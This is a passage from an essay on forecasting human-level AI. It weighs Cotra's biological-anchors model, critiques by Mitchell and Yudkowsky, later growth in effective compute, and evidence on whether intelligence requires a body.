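The number of training examples raises the same difficulty. Computers can supply 65 billion hours of video games, but a million robots working day and night would need more than seven years to collect as many hours of physical experience, and this is the amount for a network smaller than a mouse's brain. One reason Karnofsky gives that the forecast could be too early is that it may be prohibitively hard to arrange for an AI to make a huge number of attempts at the tasks that matter. Text is more plentiful, but it may be a poor substitute. A reader who commented on Cotra's update estimated that a person takes in about 10¹⁵ bits through the senses and only about 10¹⁰ bits of language. The reader suspected that people learn so much from so little language partly because they have already learned through their senses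 how the world works, though the case of Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from infancy, suggests that this effect is limited.

The evolution anchor counts only the computation inside nervous systems, although evolution also produced bodies and emotions. As with Moravec's survival experiments, engineers would also need a substitute for the bodies and the world that tested them. Cotra expected simulating an environment to take much less computation than running the AI in it. That is reasonable for a network on the scale of a human brain but doubtful for the average ancestor in her estimate, a worm at 10⁴ FLOP/s, whose muscles and surroundings could easily take more computation to simulate than its neurons. She also pointed out that engineers could use less computation than evolution did, because natural selection used far larger populations than it needed and its tests of fitness were noisy.

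Cotra defined the reserved 10% as the chance that no anchor would be high enough "even given access to the requisite data and environments". It covers the possibility that training takes more computation than evolution did, but not a shortage of suitable experience, so it does not fully account for Mitchell's objection.

Learning accounts for most of Cotra's estimate, so Mitchell's objection has little force as a claim that she ignored it. The objection is stronger against her assumption that the experience needed for learning will be available when the computation is. Her 2022 revision made the forecast less dependent on that assumption, because AI research consists largely of writing code. Cotra observed that most of the reasoning behind a program is visible in the program, while a biology paper omits much of the thinking and laboratory work behind it.

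### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the whole method for a reason almost opposite to Mitchell's. He argued that a machine that works differently from a brain may need very different resources, so the brain's consumption is weak evidence of the machine's. He compared the forecast to predicting that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because a brain uses 20 watts. He also expected new AI techniques to make the calculation irrelevant before the forecast date.

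*Bio Anchors*, an online archive page, excerpts Yudkowsky's critique, which he wrote as a dialogue. An imaginary defender of the report says that the same method would have pointed to around 2050 even if applied years earlier. Yudkowsky answers, "It's never worked. It's never going to work." He predicts that two years before the end of the world, someone will publish another such estimate that still puts human-level AI thirty years away.

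Mitchell and Yudkowsky agree, for different reasons, that an estimate of the brain's computing power is a poor guide to machines. Mitchell thinks the estimate leaves out things that intelligence needs. Yudkowsky rejects the unstated premise of her argument, that a machine must need what a human needs. If he is right, transformative AI could come much sooner than Cotra forecast.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, replied that Yudkowsky had mostly attacked assumptions the report does not make. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he accepts most of the specific criticisms he has heard but still finds the method useful for bounding timelines. He thinks the evolution anchor is very conservative, because machine learning makes progress much faster than natural selection did. If training runs approach even that scale this century, he argues,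 anyone confident that transformative AI will not arrive by then has to explain why so much computation would not be enough.

This is a good answer to Yudkowsky, since an upper limit still holds if a machine needs less computation than a brain. It is a weaker answer to Mitchell, who can say that the computation would not be enough because the machine would have nothing suitable to learn from. Karnofsky concedes that the method treats computing power as the bottleneck.

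### Growth in effective compute since 2020

In 2023 Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy published a successor to Cotra's model in which AI increasingly speeds up its own development. The blogger Scott Alexander compared both forecasts with later data in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), drawing on John Crox's 2025 review of Davidson's model. Cotra and Davidson had assumed that effective compute, the amount of computation multiplied by the gain from more efficient algorithms, would grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Physical computation alone grew 3.6-fold, as much as they had expected from hardware, spending and algorithms together. Crox's own comparison gives a wider gap, about 12-fold against 2.5-fold in the original version of Davidson's model.

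The largest error was in algorithms. The forecasts assumed they would become about 30% more efficient each year, but they became three times as efficient each year. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this trend than on any other. Her main evidence was a study in which the computation needed to reach a fixed score on an image recognition task fell 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. She deliberately assumed slower progress for transformative AI. As Alexander explains, later research found that algorithms improve faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and this image task had become easy.

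The error has a large effect on the projected cost of the median medium-horizon run. At the slower rate, the cost falls to about $70 billion by 2050. If algorithms triple in efficiency every year and everything else, including the brain-based part of the estimate, stays the same, the run costs about $80 billion in 2031. Alexander finds that the choice of anchor matters little by comparison, since keeping only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the forecast.

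He also reports that Davidson's model gives about 2030 once Crox has corrected the growth rates, but the growth rates are only part of the reason. In Crox's review, correcting them moves full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also reduced the requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² effective FLOP, by estimating that the AI systems of 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research and extrapolating from there to all tasks. With both changes the model gives late 2028, and Crox's overall estimate is around 2030. Crox based the new requirement on what AI can do, not on the brain, so the 2030 date is weak evidence for the anchors.

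Direct tests of the anchors are only beginning. GPT-3's training in 2020 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. If effective computation grew 10.7-fold a year from then, the largest training runs of 2026 would use about 5 × 10²⁹ effective FLOP. That is well above the median of the lifetime anchor and about a twentieth of the median of the short-horizon anchor. Economic growth has not accelerated tenfold, so the lifetime anchor looks too low, as Cotra suspected. At the same pace, training runs would pass the medium-horizon anchor in about 2031 and the long-horizon anchor in about 2034. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, doubt that computation will keep growing this fast through 2030, and a slowdown would push those dates back.

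Alexander considers the short-horizon anchor already refuted, because AI can do tasks that take people hours and is still not transformative. But he confuses Cotra's horizon, which is the amount of experience behind each training example, with the length of task that a finished system can complete. Cotra had acknowledged that training on short examples might produce skills that extend to long tasks, so success at hours-long tasks does not show that training needed a long horizon.

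The known error made Cotra's forecast too late, by about twenty years in Alexander's judgement, whereas Mitchell warns against forecasts that are too early. Part of the error came from a caution like Mitchell's. Cotra assumed slower progress in algorithms partly because transformative AI might need separate advances in vision, language and motor control. The forecast could still contain a second error in the opposite direction, because the growth figures measure how quickly developers gain effective compute, not how much a system needs or whether it also needs experience that computation cannot supply.

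## Whether intelligence needs a body

Faster growth in effective compute brings human-level AI closer only if computation can supply what machines lack. Mitchell doubts that it can, because human intelligence depends on the body (premise 2) and machine intelligence presumably depends on the same things (premise 3). Moravec, Kurzweil, Carlsmith and Cotra do not seem to have answered her by name, so the replies come mostly from commentators, many of them on internet forums. They often answer different claims, because "depends on the body" could mean that the body adds computation, that it provides the experience needed for learning, that it takes part in thinking itself, or that the mind's components cannot be separated.

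### The delay from extra computation

*Review of “Why AI is Harder Than We Think”*, a 2021 post on the forum LessWrong, treats the body as additional hardware. A person doing geometry may use the eyes, arms and hands, so the reviewer allows that the whole person might use more computing power than the brain has. But the reviewer thinks that even needing a hundred times more computing power would not matter in the end, since AI researchers have usually done better by adding computation than by copying human insight.

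The reviewer does not say how long the delay would be, but it can be estimated from growth rates. If effective compute grows by a factor *g* each year, a requirement *k* times larger takes ln(*k*)/ln(*g*) years longer to meet. The table uses annual growth of 10.7-fold (the recent estimate for effective compute) and 3.6-fold (the estimate for physical computation alone).

| Extra computation for the body | Delay at 10.7-fold growth | Delay at 3.6-fold growth |
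|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.3 years | 0.5 years |
| 10 times | 1.0 years | 1.8 years |
| 100 times | 1.9 years | 3.6 years |

This calculation somewhat favors the forecasters because it assumes that training computation rises only as much as running computation. In Cotra's formula, a larger network also needs more training examples. A network 100 times larger would need about 40 times as many, so training it would take about 4,000 times as much computation. The delay would then be 3.5 years at the faster rate and 6.5 years at the slower one, which is still small for a forecast spanning decades.

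A factor of 100 is also generous to Mitchell. A commenter on the review objected that nearly all control of movement happens in the brain, so the right factor is about 1. Counting on fingers or writing notes moves only a tiny amount of the work outside the head. By the commenter's estimate, the brain's synapses hold about 344 terabytes, far more than fingers or a page of handwriting can hold, and a computer can have a large and perfect working memory at almost no cost.

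So a forecaster can accept this version of premise 2 and move the predicted date only a few years later. The calculation doesn't rebut the other versions, because it assumes that more chips could replace whatever the body contributes.

### Experience from acting on the world

The same commenter offered a better argument for having a body. An AI learning how a baby's blocks behave could watch thousands of hours of video, or it could control a pair of robot hands and be rewarded for putting the blocks into arrangements it has not seen before. In a video, a tower may fall just after one person touches it and another bumps the table, and the AI has to guess which event caused the fall. With robot hands, it can push a block, then set up the same scene and leave the block alone. Only the push has changed, so any difference in the result shows what the push caused. Passive data rarely allow such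 controlled comparisons.

Mitchell's later statements are closest to this version of the claim. In an interview with El País (2024), *The big leap in artificial intelligence will come when it is inserted into robots*, she said much common sense comes only through experience and is not encoded in language. A machine may therefore have to experience the world as people do. She suspects the leap will come when a machine "actively experiences the world like a child does", though she called this a subject of big debate. Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl, in *Position: A Call for Embodied AI*, likewise want to replace learning from static data with agents that perceive, act and remember.

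However, the blocks show the value of *action*, and a machine can act without a body. The commenter accepts this, saying that a high-fidelity simulation would work as well as robots, that the robots need not look human, and that the AI could learn from their records afterwards. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, said in the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of Mitchell's paper (2021) that programs trained by reinforcement learning, which learn from rewards for what they do, already have perceptions and actions.

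Language models that use tools can also intervene and see the result. A coding agent, for example, can change one line of a program, run it and read the error message. A proof checker gives similar feedback on a proposed proof. The computer is the environment for these tasks, so the AI loses nothing by staying inside it. But to train an AI to fold laundry, developers need either robots or a simulation of cloth, and the AI can learn from the simulation only the physics that its programmers included.

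Mitchell describes a self-driving car that braked suddenly because a billboard advertisement showed a stop sign. She thinks machines can avoid such mistakes only when they understand the world as people do. The example shows that the car missed something obvious to a driver. It is weaker evidence that the car needed to learn as a child does, because a system could also learn about signs on billboards from enough recordings.

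Training on text has gone further than Mitchell expected. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she says "I never would've dreamed it" of what developers achieved by training on human language and images. *Language writ large*, a paper on how chatbots do so well, notes that they lack *sensorimotor grounding*, the connection between words and things that people get from their senses and actions. It suggests that human language at a large enough scale has constraints of its own that account for some of the chatbots' coherence. If that is right, chatbots benefit from the bodies of the people who wrote the text. Bodies would then be necessary for producing the data, but this would push back a forecast date only where there isn't enough text.

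### Experiments on the body's part in thinking

The third version of premise 2 is that the body does some of the thinking, or that the brain thinks by using the systems that move and sense the body. Psychologists can test parts of this claim, and one of their best-known experiments has held up poorly.

In 2002 Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak asked people to judge whether sentences made sense and to answer by moving a hand towards the body or away from it. Some sentences described a movement, such as "Art handed you the pen". In the first experiment, with 35 people, answers were 155 milliseconds faster (nearly 9% of the average response time) when the hand moved in the direction the sentence described. This is called the action-sentence compatibility effect. The usual explanation is that people understand the sentence by simulating the action in the brain's motor system, which prepares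 the matching movement.

Morey, Kaschak and colleagues repeated a version of the experiment in 18 laboratories for *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)* (2021). Glenberg was also a co-author. Participants held down a key while they listened to a sentence. If it made sense, they released the key and pressed another. The colour of a square on the screen determined whether the second key was nearer to the body or further away. The team decided in advance that an effect below 2.5% would be negligible and that only one above 5% would agree with the earlier literature.

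After exclusions, 1,278 participants remained, and no laboratory found a reliable effect. The 903 native English speakers took an average of about 1,935 milliseconds to release the key, whether or not the directions matched.

Defenders of embodied cognition can reply with two observations from *Embodied Processing at Six Linguistic Granularity Levels*, a consensus paper from the field. In almost every laboratory, the participants fell into two clusters, one with the expected effect and one with its reverse, and the procedure was complex. But the usual explanation predicts only the first cluster, so defenders would still need to explain why participants in the second slowed down.

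Even if the effect is real, it may not show that people simulate the whole event a sentence describes. *Sentence-based mental simulations* points out that the sentences often ended with words like "to you", so people might have reacted just to those last words.

Morey and colleagues concluded that their result undermines experiments of this type, but that brain recordings still show motor activity while people process language. However, motor activity during a task could be a by-product of understanding, so it does not show that the task needs it. Mitchell did not base her argument on the effect they tested.

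*Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* explains that people born without a particular limb offer a more direct test. If thinking about hand movements relies on simulating them, people who have never made those movements should be worse at thinking about them.

In *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions*, Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2023) tested eight people born with absent or severely shortened arms against 27 controls. In one experiment, they showed films of an actress miming 20 arm actions, such as playing the guitar. The first clip of each action lasted a third of a second, and the clips then got longer in steps. The people born without typical arms needed a median of 4.3 steps to recognise an action and the controls 4.7, so never having made these movements did not impair their recognition.

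In another experiment, the films showed only 12 dots of light at an actor's joints. Seven of the eight (the eighth also lacked legs) recognised a median of 10 out of 20 arm actions, compared with 14 for the controls. On actions that did not depend on the arms, they recognised 18 and the controls 17. Both groups recognised nearly all of the same arm actions in ordinary films.

Vannuscorps and Caramazza had earlier studied five of these people and concluded that vision alone was enough to recognize movements even from the dots, because two of the five did well. Results from the larger group changed their minds, and they now think that simulating a movement helps when the image is poor but that ordinary recognition works without it.

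That is evidence against a strong version of premise 2, but only for arms. All eight people had lived and acted in bodies, and nobody can test a person who has never had one. They might also have developed unusually good visual systems to compensate. Vannuscorps and Caramazza think this less likely, and *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* includes the same caveat about people whose faces have been paralysed from birth. Compensation would seriously complicate the study of typical brains, but it hardly matters for premise 3, because a brain that finds another way to do the task is evidence that another way exists.

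Language models have no body, so their judgements can be compared with those of people, who do. Researchers give a model much the same instructions as human raters and ask it to score, for example from 0 to 5, how strongly people experience the thing a word names through a given sense or part of the body. Xu and colleagues made such a comparison in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, welcomed it as a way to separate what people learn from language from what they learn through the senses and movement. According to *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, Xu and colleagues' results suggest that models do poorly on these word ratings, though they do well on many other kinds. This is roughly what Mitchell would predict. But a later study by Wu and colleagues found that further training on some of the human ratings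 substantially improved the models' scores.

The improvement suggests that some of what people learn through their bodies can reach a machine as numbers, though it does not give the model the experience of kicking a ball. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* treats the effect of missing grounding as an open question that experiments can address, which seems right. But the paper is about whether language models are good models of the *human* mind, and a machine could do a person's work even if it were a poor model of a person.

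### Whether the components can come apart

Mitchell's broadest claim is that reasoning may be inseparable from emotion, desire and social life. She returned to it in a 2024 essay for *Science*, writing that many who study biological intelligence doubt that its "cognitive" aspects can be "captured in a disembodied machine". She added that cooperating with and learning from other people probably matter more to a person's success than individual "optimization power".

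Bowen Xu (2024), a doctoral student who works on general AI, translated the essay into Chinese and answered it in *Response to “Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence”*. He accepts that an individual's abilities depend on its body, but argues that a system can use specialised knowledge for particular problems and still have a general way of learning. He also argues that researchers get the concept of intelligence by abstracting from people, animals, groups and perhaps aliens, deliberately leaving out biological details. This directly challenges premise 3, although Mitchell could answer that their disagreement is about whether emotion is just a detail.

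Eevee, the user who posted Mitchell's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought Mitchell had wrongly assumed that an advanced AI would have to resemble the human mind. In Eevee's view, embodied cognition shows at most that a mind without a body is probably harder to build. The LessWrong reviewer accused Mitchell of committing the third fallacy on her own list, describing machines in human terms, and noted that systems trained on human data pick up human biases without anyone intending it. If intelligence requires culture and bias, a language model may acquire them by default, but it is less clear whether it acquires anything that serves the same function as emotion.

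Ngo mainly objected that embodied cognition is "a very slippery concept". If it means that concepts draw on several senses, then CLIP, an OpenAI program that links images with text, already qualifies. If it means that thought is tied to perception, action and emotion, then reinforcement learning covers the first two. As for emotion, Ngo called it "a big leap" from the body's role in human emotion to the claim that a system without a body cannot have emotions.

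The complaint is fair to the general label. *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them*, a paper from within the field, distinguishes the body's influence, such as that of being left-handed, from the influence of the immediate situation and of regularities in the environment, such as gravity. The complaint is less fair to specific hypotheses such as the prediction about sentences and hand movements, which was precise enough to fail a test. Mitchell's claim that the components of intelligence cannot be separated has no comparable test, because she does not specify what a machine without emotions should be unable to do.

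In early 2026, the researchers Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* that existing AI already has general intelligence. In response to the objection that intelligence needs a body, they argue that people would consider an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence. Readers quote this response in the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous.

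Hawking is a poor example because he had a body, as the commenter Will Conner objected. Hawking had also grown up able to walk and use his hands. The alien is a better example, though it may have had a body when it learned what it knows. Another commenter, Daniel Story, noticed that the four define general intelligence by the cognitive tasks that *humans* can do, but then call it anthropocentric to include tasks that involve movement.

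Luke Muehlhauser, who had studied past AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy (Muehlhauser 2016), had a different complaint. In the forum discussion, he wished that sceptics such as Mitchell would build models and make quantified predictions, as Cotra and Kurzweil had. He could not tell whether Mitchell expected human-level AI later than the forecasters did. The researcher Carl Shulman replied that Mitchell sometimes mentioned timelines of more than a century. In 2023 he added that a tweet of hers looked like "vague backtracking".

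Mitchell can point out a gap in someone else's argument without giving a forecast date of her own. But because she gives none, nobody can say how much later a forecast should be if intelligence needs a body, or check her position against events. Neither Muehlhauser nor Shulman discussed whether a body is necessary.

### AI without bodies in late 2026

AI systems without bodies now prove major theorems, and AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. These results refute the claim that a machine needs a body of its own for difficult reasoning. But the systems learned from the writing of people with bodies, so the results do not show that the same reasoning could have arisen without such people.

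Mitchell discussed AI's progress in mathematics with Quanta Magazine in July 2026, after an AI had solved the mathematician Paul Erdős's long-standing unit distance problem. She said that joining two unexpected areas of mathematics in a way that works is creative. She also recommended a book by George Lakoff and Rafael Núñez, who hold that mathematical ideas come from bodily metaphors and that embodiment is important to understanding them. People may have formed the ideas that way, but a machine has evidently been able to use them in proofs without learning them through a body. Inventing new concepts may be different, and her interviewer, the mathematician Steven Strogatz, thought AI was not yet so good at that.

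Mitchell does not accept that success in mathematics must carry over to everything else. She compares it to Deep Blue's victory at chess and appeals again to the idea behind Moravec's paradox. She also cites radiology. In 2016 Hinton predicted that AI would replace radiologists within about five years. Ten years later there is a shortage of them, although AI beats doctors on tests of reading scans. She argues that a job is more than a series of well-defined tasks. This is a good reason to be cautious about benchmarks, but it is a different argument from the one about bodies, since much of what the tests omit is also cognitive.

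The Santa Fe Institute's *Looking at AGI through the lens of natural intelligence* (2026) reports on a working group that Mitchell ran with the neuroscientist John Krakauer that spring. There she said that cognitive scientists think of intelligence as "much broader than just solving tasks", and the institute includes physical interaction with the world in its account of intelligence. By that standard, no theorem prover could count as fully intelligent. Most forecasters use the narrower standard of performance on cognitive tasks, so the lack of a body would matter only if it impaired that performance. In 2024, Mitchell thought human-level AI was possible, though she told El País that it would be difficult and was not close.

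Physical tasks give Mitchell's view more support. In the *Science* essay that Bowen Xu translated, she observed that a program that wins at chess had been much easier to build than a robot that folds laundry or fixes plumbing, and that researchers had therefore narrowed the definition of general AI to cognitive tasks. OpenAI, for example, aims at systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work", and she took the word "most" to leave out jobs that need physical skill. A forecast of general AI defined this way can come true while robots still lag behind people. Mitchell would expect this lag if machines have to learn through a body, but it would also occur if developers had much less data about movement than about language.
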